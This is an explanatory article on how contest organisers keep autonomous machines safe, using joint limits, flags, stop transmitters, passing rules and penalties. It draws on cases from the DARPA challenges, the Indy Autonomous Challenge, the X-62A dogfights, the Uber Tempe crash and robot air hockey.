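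A net also has to bulge to stop a drone. The 220-gram drone from the opening section carries 53 joules, so stopping it over half a metre takes an average force of about 106 newtons, roughly the weight of an 11 kg object. A 3 kg drone at 100 km/h carries about 1,160 joules and needs about 2,300 newtons over the same distance. A slacker net reduces the force but bulges further, so people have to stand further back. The mesh openings have to be smaller than the drone, and a propeller fragment may still get through.

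Fighting robots need walls that stop fragments as well as whole machines. The arena of the American television contest BattleBots is 48 feet (about 15 metres) square, and its clear walls are made of polycarbonate, a plastic that tends to bend where glass would shatter. If a 200-gram tooth breaks off a weapon at 400 km/h, it carries about 1,230 joules, slightly more than the 3 kg drone, and may concentrate that energy on an area a few centimetres across. Fragments can also fly upwards, so a safe arena needs a roof. The walls don't protect anyone inside with a live robot, so crews also need a reliable way to switch the machines off before they go in.

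### Limits on a machine that stays in place

A robot arm bolted to a table can't leave the course, but it can still swing too far or push too hard. Limits on its joints work like a geofence, with angles instead of coordinates. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* uses almost the same formula for a research arm with seven joints. The permitted speed of a joint is √(2aD) − c, where D is the angle left before the joint's limit, a is a set deceleration and c is a fixed deduction that serves much the same purpose as the allowance for delay.

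For the joint at the arm's base, a is 6 rad/s² and c is 0.66 rad/s. The joint may normally turn at up to 2.62 rad/s (150 degrees a second). The permitted speed starts to fall about 51 degrees before the limit, drops to about 25 degrees a second with 6 degrees left, and reaches zero with 2 degrees left. If a program commands a higher speed than is permitted, the arm aborts the movement.

The Real Robot Challenge applied limits of this kind to code that its organisers had not written. *Real Robot Challenge* (Bauer, Wüthrich and colleagues, 2021) describes how teams worldwide submitted programs to a row of robots in Tübingen, Germany. Each robot, called a TriFinger, has three fingers with three joints each, and the task was to push or lift a small object to a target. In 2020 seven teams reached the stage with real robots and ran them for about 250 hours. The programs started automatically, so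 nobody had to stand by.

The teams' programs never controlled the motors directly. Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues explain in *TriFinger* (2020) that every command passes through a separate program, the back-end, which can change it before it reaches the motors. The back-end caps the motor current, damps fast movements and pushes a joint back if it goes out of range. If commands arrive late, it can shut the robot down. The motor electronics have their own time-out, so the motors also shut down if the whole computer crashes.

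The Real Robot Challenge's *About the Robot Platform* lists the limits for the 2020 contest. The middle joint of each finger, for example, could move from 0 to 1.57 radians, a quarter turn. If a team ordered a position outside the range, the software replaced it with the nearest permitted one, and if a joint moved far outside its range, the robot stopped with an error. The maximum torque was 0.396 newton metres, which at 16 centimetres from the joint is a push of about 2.5 newtons, the weight of a 250-gram object. The Real Robot Challenge's *Robot Interface* explains that teams could compare the command they had sent with the one the robot carried out, which showed them when their program had hit a limit.

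These checks protect the robot more than its surroundings. They don't stop the fingers from hitting each other, because the hardware can withstand the collisions. They also don't limit where an object goes after a finger releases it, and Wüthrich and colleagues showed that a TriFinger can throw light objects several metres. For work on a table, Wüthrich's team designed a raised rim, which was 39 centimetres across in the contest. The rim keeps a pushed cube within reach, but a thrown cube could go over it.

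Greenhouses pose a slower version of the problem. In the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, run by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands, teams compete to grow the most profitable crop by remote control. *Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes the second contest, in which five teams each controlled a 96-square-metre compartment for about five months. Their programs sent target values, called setpoints, for variables such as carbon dioxide or screen position to a separate process computer, which operated the equipment. The floor heating could deliver at most 180 watts per square metre, and the supply of carbon dioxide, which makes plants grow faster, was limited to 15 grams per square metre an hour.

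Such a cap limits the rate of dosing but not the total dose. In a sealed compartment five metres high, 15 grams per square metre an hour would raise the carbon dioxide concentration by about 1,600 parts per million every hour, ignoring what the plants absorb. The concentration would pass 5,000 parts per million, a common workplace limit for an eight-hour day, in about three hours. With a working sensor, dosing would stop long before that. With a sensor stuck on a low reading, it would continue, just as a geofence can fail to stop a machine when its satellite position is wrong. Staff worked in these compartments, so an independent gas alarm would be sensible.

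For the fourth contest, in 2024, Wageningen University & Research's *Criteria, rules & regulations* (2024) required teams to hand over their programs, which the organisers would first test in an empty greenhouse. Maree, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato*, report that the organisers fixed each watering at one minute, or 20 millilitres per pot, and let the programs choose the interval. One program based its watering on the weight of some pots on a scale. Because of a mix-up over how many pots should be on the scale, it stopped watering altogether until people overruled it. The fixed dose limited each watering but did not guarantee that any would take place, so where stopping can do harm, a limit needs a minimum as well as a maximum.

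### Which boundaries survive a faulty contestant

| Boundary | What has to work | Does it rely on the contestant's program? |
|---|---|---|
| Desert corridor | The vehicle's steering and position estimate, or an official with a stop button | Yes, until the official steps in |
| Pit-lane slow zone | The car's position estimate and speed control | Yes |
| Drone geofence on a separate autopilot | The autopilot and its position estimate | No, if the contestant can't change the settings |
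| TriFinger joint and torque limits | The joint sensors and the organisers' back-end | No |
| Greenhouse equipment capacity | The size or setting of the heater, valve or pump | No |
| Concrete, nets and arena walls | Enough strength and height | No |

A boundary can be strong even if it is made of software. The TriFinger limits are software, but the organisers wrote them and the contestants' commands couldn't bypass them. One way to test for this is to replace the contestant's program with one that sends random commands. Wüthrich and colleagues did almost the same thing when they ran random movements, including collisions, on two of the contest robots continuously for a week, and nothing broke. Two robots are a small sample, but few racing teams could offer even that much evidence that their pit-lane limit works.

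The slow zone would have no effect on a racing car that was sending itself random commands. If the crews' safety depends on the 30 mph limit, electronics that the team's program can't override should enforce it. Something independent of the car's own position estimate, such as a radio beacon at the pit entrance, should trigger the limit. Until that system is in place, the crews have to rely on a wall between them and the lane.

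## What can a human override, and how fast?

A person watching a machine may notice trouble that its software and geofence both miss, such as a driverless truck rolling towards a building it hasn't detected. Organisers have put that person in different places. In DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge, a driver with a stop transmitter followed each robot. The Indy Autonomous Challenge directs its cars remotely with digital flags. In DARPA's dogfights between an AI and a human pilot, safety pilots sat inside the AI's aircraft. How much harm they could prevent depended largely on the machine's speed and the consequences they faced for stepping in.

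### A driver behind every robot

*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) explains that each of the 11 robots in the Urban Challenge final had a chase driver who could pause or disable it. An operations centre tracked every vehicle and, according to DARPA, could send a stop command to all the robots at once. The chase driver had the closest view of one robot, but the centre was better placed to see which robots were about to cross paths.

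The stops prevented some damage. Officials halted TerraMax, a military truck, moments before it would have driven into the base's old commissary. In *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications*, McBride, Ivan and colleagues (2008) describe two more qualifying-round cases, both involving their converted Ford pickup. On one run the pickup jumped a kerb, which shook a memory chip loose and crashed the program that read its main laser scanner. The pickup then had no obstacles left on its map and drifted at idle speed until officials paused it just short of a plastic banner.

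On its next run, the truck rolled across a street and onto a lawn, and this time the pause command did not stop it. The truck had waited in the sun for seven hours, and its brake controller had overheated and stopped applying pressure. Officials then sent the disable command, which worked because it applied the parking brake instead. If the disable command had used the same brake controller, it would have failed too.

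Officials also used the pause to resolve traffic conflicts. When Cornell University's car, Skynet, pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a queue, McBride's truck turned into the same street and came towards it. Officials paused both, then released the truck first and Skynet once the truck had passed. Another robot then approached, so they paused Skynet again, and Skynet's chase driver moved aside to let it through. The other robot's chase driver didn't trust Skynet and drove over the kerb to stay clear of it, which Fletcher and colleagues say was not physically necessary.

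Chase vehicles made the traffic safer but also heavier. The course held 11 robots, 11 chase vehicles and 30 other human-driven cars. The queue that Skynet tried to pass included a chase vehicle waiting behind its robot.

### Control by flag

Race control in the Indy Autonomous Challenge has no driver near the car and relies on flags. Five of them slow a car, stop it or send it back to the pits:

| Flag | What the car must do |
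|---|---|
| Red | Stop immediately |
| Yellow | Slow down and stay below a set speed |
| Black | Return to the pits |
| Purple | Shut off the engine, for example after a spin or crash |
| "Meatball" | Cut its top speed by at least 15 per cent for the rest of the run |

The yellow-flag speed limit has varied. *HALO* gives it as 65 mph (105 km/h), while the Indy Autonomous Challenge's time-trial rules set it at 75 mph (121 km/h). The time-trial rules don't limit the speed of a black-flagged car until it enters the pit lane, so a black flag alone is a poor choice for a car that is damaged or handling badly.

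The meatball flag is named after the black flag with an orange disc that officials in human motor racing use to call in a car with a mechanical problem. In the Indy series, a team that notices its car behaving badly at high speed can ask officials to send the flag, and the officials check that the car has slowed enough. Cutting speed by 15 per cent reduces the car's kinetic energy and braking distance by about 28 per cent. Because the car can keep running, the flag is useful when something looks wrong but the cause is unclear.

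A flag also has to work alongside the car's other safeguards. The monitor in *HALO* sets a new target speed only when the flag changes colour. If it kept repeating the yellow-flag speed, it could overwrite a lower speed that another safety program had chosen. But if a faulty program raised the target speed while the flag stayed yellow, this monitor would not bring it back down.

In the time trial, flags may be protecting people on the track. After a car's two timed laps, the organisers start placing pylons on the front straight for an obstacle test while the car is still circulating. The car gets a yellow flag before the last corner, then a red flag that should stop it at a designated place. It gets a green flag once officials have checked the pylons. A lap of Indianapolis is about four kilometres, so a car that failed to respond to the flags and continued at 70 m/s would be back in under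 a minute. The purple flag is a weak fallback because a coasting car takes so long to stop. Anyone placing pylons would be safer if they started after the car had stopped.

### What it costs to intervene

Teams can stop their own cars too. On the Virginia group's car, the operator in the pits shuts off the engine by pressing two joystick buttons together, which makes an accidental shutdown less likely. In testing, the operator can also override the throttle and brakes. In time trials, the rules permit only a "kill switch" for problems that can't wait for race control, and even handling the joystick to use it ends the run.

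Suppose a team sees something odd in its data. Let R be what finishing the run is worth to the team, C the cost of a crash, and p the probability of a crash if the car continues. Stopping costs R for certain. Continuing costs p(R + C) on average, because a crash ends the run as well. A team that considers only those costs will stop the car when

p > R / (R + C)

If the loss from a crash would be four times the value of the run, the team waits to stop until the chance of a crash exceeds 20 per cent. If the team could stop and try again, losing only time worth a tenth of the run's value, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent. The formula leaves out injuries to anyone else, which strengthens the case for letting judges hold the stop button, as they do in the IGVC.

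The rules protect teams from some equipment failures. A team automatically gets another attempt if the engine won't start when officials send the signal to start it, if the gearbox sticks in first gear, or if race control sends the wrong flag. It also gets one if the car stops because it has received no flag data for more than ten seconds. These exceptions are sensible because a team has less reason to work around a fault that won't make it lose the contest.

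The rule for the wireless network is less helpful. A team whose car stops after losing the network automatically gets a second attempt only if the outage lasted at least 30 seconds. The Virginia group set its car to stop after ten seconds without contact with its pit computer, so a team with that setting would have to rely on the race director's discretion. A team that wanted to be sure of a second attempt would let its car run for another 20 seconds, or 1,400 metres at 70 m/s, with nobody in the pits able to stop it. Granting the attempt for any confirmed outage would remove that incentive.

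DARPA did not count time that a vehicle spent paused for something it had not caused, so officials could stop a robot to let another pass without affecting the result. They penalised dangerous driving separately, by adding time. This is better than counting the paused time because it penalises the behaviour that made the stop necessary.

### When a pause creates the danger

About an hour and a half into the Urban Challenge, officials nearly caused a collision by pausing a car. Knight Rider, the University of Central Florida's robot, had merged in front of Ben, the Ben Franklin Racing Team's car. The chase vehicle that was supposed to supervise Knight Rider couldn't fit into the gap and ended up behind Ben.

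The cars then entered George Boulevard, which had two lanes in their direction. Every robot started in the left lane and had to move to the right one before the turn at the end. Officials waited for Knight Rider to move right, then paused it. They expected Ben to continue in the left lane, followed by the chase vehicle, which could then rejoin its robot. But Ben had already checked that the right lane had enough space and started moving into it, and officials paused it just in time to keep it from hitting the stationary Knight Rider.

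Ben's check was correct when the car made it, but the officials' pause command then made it out of date. Nobody outside the car could see that Ben's software had chosen to change lanes until the car began to move. A turn signal would have given some warning, but only if the officials saw it before sending the command.

Pausing Ben first would have been safer, because Knight Rider could then have stopped with nothing moving towards it. When several robots are close together, officials could pause them all and release them one at a time, much as they did with Skynet. DARPA could do that across the whole course. The order matters even more on a racetrack, where race control should slow the cars behind before it stops the one in front, unless the front car is about to hit someone.

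### How far a machine travels while a person reacts

Even an alert person with a finger on the button has to see the problem, recognise it and decide to press. One to two seconds is a reasonable allowance. The distance a machine covers in that time is simply its speed multiplied by the delay:

| Speed | Typical case | Distance in 1 s | Distance in 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | Robot car in a car park | 5 m | 10 m |
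| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | Racing car under a yellow flag | 30 m | 60 m |
| 70 m/s (252 km/h) | Racing car at full speed | 70 m | 140 m |

Braking adds to the distance the car travels while the human reacts. At 5 m/s, braking at 8 m/s² takes only another 1.6 metres, so an attentive chase driver can stop a robot car within a few car lengths. At 70 m/s, with a two-second reaction and the braking of 15 m/s² assumed earlier, the total stopping distance is about 303 metres.

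Someone watching from the pits also sees the car slightly late. The Virginia group's car sends data to the pits five times a second, so at 70 m/s it moves 14 metres between updates, not counting radio or display delays. When one car stopped suddenly in the 2024 Indianapolis final, its rival was 25 metres behind. If both cars brake equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. At 145 mph, that distance is about 65 metres if a person takes one second to react, so no official could have prevented a collision.

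People are still useful at these speeds when trouble develops slowly or far away. An engineer can notice that a car is drifting wider on each lap, and race control can slow the other cars for a wreck on the far side of the circuit. But a remote override does little in the last second before a collision.

### Pilots inside the aircraft

A person aboard the machine can take over without a radio delay. Four developers flew their AI agents on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard to take over (DARPA, 2023). The programme's manager said that using this aircraft let the team skip a planned stage with smaller aircraft and saved a year or more. The safety pilot's dependable way to take back control probably helped make skipping that stage acceptable, but skipping it also meant that the first flight tests involved a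 full-sized jet with people in it.

In 2023 the AI agents fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 mph (536 m/s). If that was their closing speed, they could have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited until then to judge whether the AI would turn away would have had almost no time to act.

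Other protections therefore had to work first. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the AI could fly the aircraft only after showing that it could routinely do so safely. Shortly before the live tests, the developers also added rules to keep the AI within the F-16's structural limits. Breaking Defense reports that engineers revised the flight software in as little as a day. The aircraft also had its own automatic "safety trips". Bill Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that these "protect the airplane very, very well" and that the team had not changed them. He rated every test as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

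The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently of its software, but never had to during the dogfights. When the Air Force Secretary later rode in the X-62A, a safety pilot sat behind him, as one does on every AI flight, according to FlightGlobal.

The clean record is encouraging but short. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, while Overt Defense reports 21 before the dogfights began. An AI that needed a pilot to take over on one flight in ten would still have an 11 per cent chance of completing 21 flights without a takeover. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way, so the early flights are weaker evidence about the later versions. The pilots did at least have good reason to disengage the AI promptly, because waiting too long could have killed them and disengaging would only have lost a test run.

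### When the human was the main safeguard

Unlike the X-62A team, which kept the aircraft's automatic protection, Uber's self-driving division turned off similar protection in its test cars. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

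| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects the pedestrian |
| 1.2 s | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | The operator turns the steering wheel |
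| Impact | The car is travelling at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| 0.7 s after impact | The operator brakes |

The software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without detecting the danger. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to handle people crossing outside a crosswalk.

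Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed unnecessary braking. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the software didn't alert her when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the software would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

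A second setting would have limited the benefit of removing the delay. The software allowed braking to build up by only 5 m/s² each second. At that rate, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² each second, which would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph and the car's kinetic energy to roughly a third of what it was in the actual crash. These estimates assume that the brakes follow the command perfectly and that the pedestrian stays in the way, but even a small delay in the car's arrival might have given her time to get clear.

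The car, a Volvo, came with an automatic braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also tested a standard car with a moving dummy and found that it either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. Uber and Volvo had solved the compatibility problems by December 2018, nine months after the crash.

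That left the operator to respond. The NTSB concluded that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react. The operator's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Earlier in the trip, she had taken control three seconds after the car warned her that its software was disengaging, so an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact could not have helped her.

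The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Both findings are fair, but Uber's part was more preventable. Researchers have repeatedly found that people are poor at watching for rare machine failures and get worse at it as the machine improves. The operator had completed this route in autonomous mode 73 times. Uber had already caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, yet supervisors seldom checked the recordings from its in-car cameras. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, partly to run more cars.

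Contests have probably had less of this kind of complacency, because their machines fail often and most runs are short. The Urban Challenge chase drivers also had to steer their own vehicles, which kept their eyes on the road. As AI agents become more reliable, an official with nothing to do for hours may become as inattentive as the operator in Tempe, and organisers will need to check that the official is still watching.

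When Uber resumed testing, it put the second operator back and fitted a camera that triggers an alert if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking and cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. The lower speed shortens the distance a car covers during a two-second reaction from 40 metres to 22.

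## What do contest rules forbid, and how are they enforced?

Contest rules can forbid dangerous behaviour that a stop button or a fence can't detect, such as cutting across a rival too soon after passing it. But a rule works only if the machine's program follows it or an official enforces it. Organisers therefore try to keep out machines that can't follow basic rules, starting with the command to stop.

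### Earning a place on the course

DARPA cut 89 Urban Challenge applicants to 11 finalists in several rounds, which Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *2007 Urban Challenge* describes from a competitor's perspective. Each team submitted a five-minute video that had to show its vehicle obeying an emergency stop, following a lane and passing a parked car. Officials then visited 53 teams and watched their vehicles drive a loop with a four-way junction. They invited 35 teams to an eight-day qualifying event, where the vehicles underwent another stop test.

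Princeton's car nearly failed the stop test. Princeton Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *Urban Challenge Blog* (2007) reports that a computer crashed on the start line, then the software failed to locate the car, and the team's 30 minutes ran out. After more trouble with the brakes, the car passed with minutes to spare, but it did not reach the final. It had met the video requirements in April, but that was a poor guide to whether it would stop in October, so a stop test is most useful just before the machine runs.

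One qualifying course made the robots merge into two-way traffic with human drivers, who honked to alert officials when a robot drove aggressively. In eight days, the robots hit only one traffic vehicle. Fletcher and colleagues explain that MIT and Cornell had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly because this course had heavy oncoming traffic and concrete barriers. In the final, the same tuning contributed to a collision between the two cars on a one-way road, where there was no oncoming traffic.

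The Indy Autonomous Challenge also made teams meet requirements in testing before its first race in 2021, according to *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023). The organisers had planned to race ten cars at once, but they ran the cars one at a time instead, then two at a time in Las Vegas in January 2022.

As written, though, the 2021 Indy Autonomous Challenge rules could let a car that had ignored a flag into the final. The three places were meant for the teams with the fastest "clean" runs, in which the car obeyed every flag and avoided the obstacles. But if fewer than three teams managed a clean run, the fastest of the other teams would fill the remaining places. The cars still ran alone in the final, which limited the danger, but leaving a place empty would have been safer.

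### How one car may pass another

Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES* gives the rules for the Las Vegas race, which assign each car a role. The defender keeps to the inner half of the track and holds a set speed to within 5 per cent. The attacker catches up, passes on the outside, gets 30 metres ahead and moves to the inner half. The cars then swap roles.

Each car gets one attempt at each speed. If both succeed, the speed goes up. If only one succeeds, it wins the match. If neither does, the team that qualified faster goes through, so its opponent can't advance by playing safe.

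The rules give a sample sequence of 80, 100, 115, 125 and 130 mph, then steps of 5 mph up to 150 mph (241 km/h). The steps get smaller as the speed rises. Going from 80 to 100 mph raises a car's kinetic energy by 56 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for going from 130 to 135 mph. Officials also watch each car complete a pass before they allow it to make a faster one.

Below 130 mph, the attacker has to start and finish the pass inside a marked zone. The coordinates of its ends are about 800 metres apart. Suppose that the attacker enters the zone 2 metres behind the defender, in the outer lane, and that each car is 5 metres long. To get 30 metres clear, it has to gain

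2 + 5 + 5 + 30 = 42 metres

While the attacker covers 800 metres, the defender can therefore cover no more than 758. The attacker must average at least 5.5 per cent faster than the defender, or 132 mph against 125, and slightly more because it must also cross the centreline before the zone ends. At 130 mph and above, the zone is a full lap of about 2.4 km, and the attacker needs an advantage of less than 2 per cent. With a short zone, officials know where to expect a pass, but the attacker has to go faster.

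### What a 30-metre gap assumes

The contest rules require the attacker to stay at least 2 metres to the side of the defender and, when their paths cross, at least 30 metres behind or ahead. These minimum gaps are called separation distances. At 130 mph (58 m/s), a car covers 30 metres in about half a second. If the leader brakes, the follower has that long to detect it and start braking to avoid a collision, assuming both cars brake equally hard.

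If the leader brakes harder, the follower needs a longer gap:

gap = v·t + (v²/2)(1/a₂ − 1/a₁)

Here v is the speed of both cars, t is the follower's delay, a₁ is the leader's braking and a₂ is the follower's. The first term is the distance the follower covers before it brakes. The second is the difference between the two braking distances. Colder tyres could easily cost the follower some grip, so the last column of this table assumes that it brakes at 13 m/s² while the leader brakes at 15:

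| Speed | Longest safe delay, equal braking | Longest safe delay, weaker braking behind |
|---|---|---|
| 80 mph | 0.84 s | 0.66 s |
| 100 mph | 0.67 s | 0.44 s |
| 130 mph | 0.52 s | 0.22 s |
| 150 mph | 0.45 s | 0.10 s |

The same 30-metre gap gives less protection as speed rises, while crashes become more violent. At 150 mph, the follower would need a gap of 56 metres to have 0.84 seconds to react, even if it braked as hard as the leader. A leader that hits a wall can also slow down much faster than its brakes would allow. If the leader stopped dead when both were travelling at 130 mph, the follower would need about 113 metres to stop, even if it braked instantly.

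The defender's duty to hold its speed does more to prevent a collision than the 30-metre gap does. At 130 mph, the 5 per cent tolerance lets the defender slow by at most 13 mph, so an attacker that failed to respond would take about five seconds to close the gap. But a faulty car may not hold its speed, as happened when a car stopped suddenly in the 2024 Indianapolis final.

### Rules that programs interpret differently

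Fixed roles make it fairly easy to turn the Indy rules into code. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) describes software in which the car's role and the current flag determine which of three manoeuvres the car may perform: keep its line, trail the other car at a fixed distance, or merge into another lane. The software must still determine whether a merge is safe.

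Even a plain number can be ambiguous. Under the Indy rules, a pass begins when the attacker closes the gap to less than 2 metres, but cars must also leave 2 metres of space to the side at all times. These rules are consistent if the first distance is lengthwise and the second is sideways, but a programmer who took both to mean the shortest distance between the cars would conclude that every pass broke the rules. The rules also don't specify which points on the cars to measure from. If a team measured between the centres of two cars about 1.9 metres wide, a sideways gap of 2 metres would leave only about 10 centimetres between them.

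The Urban Challenge had a harder version of this problem because its robots had to follow traffic law. According to Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007), 150 officials judged them using the California Driver Handbook. That handbook is for human drivers, who can fill in what it leaves out. DARPA's rules banned passing close to a junction but also required robots to find a way round after a prolonged lack of progress. MIT's team set its car to consider passing after ten seconds behind a stationary vehicle, but another team could reasonably have chosen thirty seconds.

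Officials twice had to pause Skynet, Cornell's car, in the oncoming lane. Skynet had followed the distance rule, since it pulled out from behind three cars and was therefore outside the no-passing area, but it still ended up facing oncoming traffic. A human driver would probably have considered whether there was a space to move back into.

Two cars' controllers can also differ on which car has the right of way, and so mispredict each other's moves. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) models a rule under which the attacker can gain the right of way during a pass. The defender must then leave the attacker enough room, provided that the room existed when the attacker gained the right of way, but the attacker remains responsible for avoiding a collision. If the cars' position estimates differ by a metre, each controller may calculate that its own car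 has the right of way.

*Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) tested a rule in simulation that let a defending car block an attacker only once. The attacker got past only when both cars' programs included the rule. An attacker without the rule stayed behind because its program treated passing as impossible, and a defender without it kept blocking. On a real track, the defender without the rule would be more dangerous, because an attacker programmed to expect only one block might move into a space just as the defender closed it.

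A2RL's final has no fixed roles. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a round in which two cars took turns starting in front, and then a final in which four cars raced freely after a rolling start. With four cars, one can attack the car ahead while defending against the car behind, so the Indy roles would not work.

In the 2024 final of the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), the leader spun and stopped, and a yellow flag limited the other cars to 40 km/h, according to The Race. SPORTbible reports that one car passed the stranded leader, but the next two stopped behind it because they would not overtake under a yellow flag. Human drivers can normally pass a car that has plainly stopped. The two cars' software treated the ban on overtaking as absolute, which left more stationary cars on the track. RACER's *Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League pushing AI tech to the limits* (2025) describes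 how A2RL also tests its sporting regulations in virtual races. These races are an inexpensive way to find such misunderstandings, as long as the teams run their real racing software.

### Penalties that arrive too late

In the Urban Challenge, each team's infractions added time to its result. Officials reviewed the infractions overnight after the race and announced the winners the next morning. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists the evaluation headings, which include collisions, vehicle separation, minimum following distance and excess delay. Because excess delay counted, a robot could not score well just by waiting for an empty road.

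A time penalty lets officials punish a small mistake without ending a team's race. But a team penalised for a risky manoeuvre can make up the lost time by driving faster elsewhere. The penalty can also prevent harm only by making teams more careful beforehand.

The Indy passing rules allow a quicker response. If a car breaks the separation rule, the race director may immediately end the match and disqualify the car. Stopping the match can help only when the danger develops slowly. An attacking car closing at 10 mph takes nearly seven seconds to cover 30 metres, so an official may have time to send a flag.

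The race director also decides who was to blame for a crash. Before the championship round, if a crash disables only one car, the other advances unless the director finds it at fault and disqualifies it. *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a simpler early version of the rules, in which an overtaking car that hit a rival holding its line was responsible and had to leave the race. Discretion lets officials deal with dangerous tactics that nobody foresaw. But a team can't program a car to obey a standard that exists only in the director's judgement, so rules should state numerical limits wherever possible.

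### Scoring safety in robot air hockey

The Robot Air Hockey Challenge did put numbers on unsafe behaviour. Liu, Günster and colleagues (2024), in *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge*, describe the 2023 contest, in which teams wrote programs to control seven-jointed robot arms. Most teams used machine learning, and the whole contest took place in simulation. In each period of up to ten seconds, a program received penalty points for every type of limit it broke:

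- 3 points if the mallet left the table area or its permitted height
- 2 points if a joint turned too far
- 1 point if a joint moved too fast
- 0.5 to 2 points if the program took longer than 20 milliseconds to compute a command

The qualifying stage had three tasks: hitting the puck, defending the goal and bringing the puck under control. The organisers ran each task 1,000 times. They classed programs with up to 500 penalty points as deployable, those with up to 1,500 as improvable, and the rest as non-deployable. They ranked programs by class first and playing ability second, so a more skilled program could not outrank one in a safer class.

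| Program | Playing score | Penalty points | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey, the winner | 73.8 | 327.5 | Deployable |
| Air-HocKIT | 66.2 | 341 | Deployable |
| RL3_polimi | 41.0 | 920 | Improvable |
| Organisers' safe-learning program | 27.8 | 33 | Deployable |
| Kalash Jain | 9.5 | 0 | Deployable |

RL3_polimi had the third-highest playing score but ranked below all eight deployable programs, including one that never scored a goal in the hitting task. The penalties also gave teams a reason to fix faults. In the first round of the later tournament, a faulty part of Air-HocKIT's program broke so many limits that the team lost many of its games. After repairs, the team's result rose from 5 points to 15 in the second round.

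The thresholds were generous, though. A tournament game had 90 ten-second periods and a limit of 45 penalty points, so a mallet could leave its permitted area in 15 of those periods and the program would still count as deployable. A brief slip drew the same penalty as staying outside for the whole ten seconds. Once a program was classed as deployable, reducing its penalties further brought no reward. The winner had about ten times as many penalty points as the organisers' safe-learning program.

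Some teams also trained their programs with penalties for breaking the limits. Liu and colleagues found that this could work in familiar situations but fail catastrophically in unfamiliar ones. Teams that relied more on conventional engineering, such as calculating the joint angles needed to keep the mallet at the right height, generally stayed within the limits better.

After the contest, the organisers ran the top three programs on real arms. Gathering data, computing a command and carrying it out took about 40 milliseconds, a delay that was not part of the programs' training. Movements that were safe in simulation could therefore damage the real arms, and the organisers had to add a separate safety layer to prevent this.

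## Why did robot cars collide in the DARPA challenges?

The DARPA challenges had most of the safeguards described so far, including stop transmitters, route boundaries, qualifying tests and penalties. Robot vehicles still drove through a fence and over a concrete barrier, and in 2007 robots collided with each other twice. The vehicles logged their sensor readings and commands, so their builders could trace several of these incidents to particular design decisions.

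### Alone in the desert

In the 2004 race, the vehicles got into trouble on their own. To finish the course in ten hours, a vehicle had to average nearly 15 mph, with bursts of up to 50 mph on the flat. Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) compares this with the laboratory robots of the time, which avoided table legs at one or two miles an hour. Overbot reproduces DARPA's notes on how the runs ended. Caltech's truck veered off course after 1.3 miles, went through a fence and couldn't get back through it. Another vehicle got stuck on a bank of earth after 7.4 miles, and the rubber on its front wheels caught fire.

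Caltech's next entry, a van called Alice, came much closer to hurting someone in 2005. University of Florida's *UF robot car, though not a winner, turns in exciting performance* (2005) describes how the van swerved into a concrete barrier, knocked it over, and began climbing an embankment towards the press area. It stopped a few feet short of a chain-link fence where reporters and photographers were standing. Officials paused the other vehicles until the van was out of the way.

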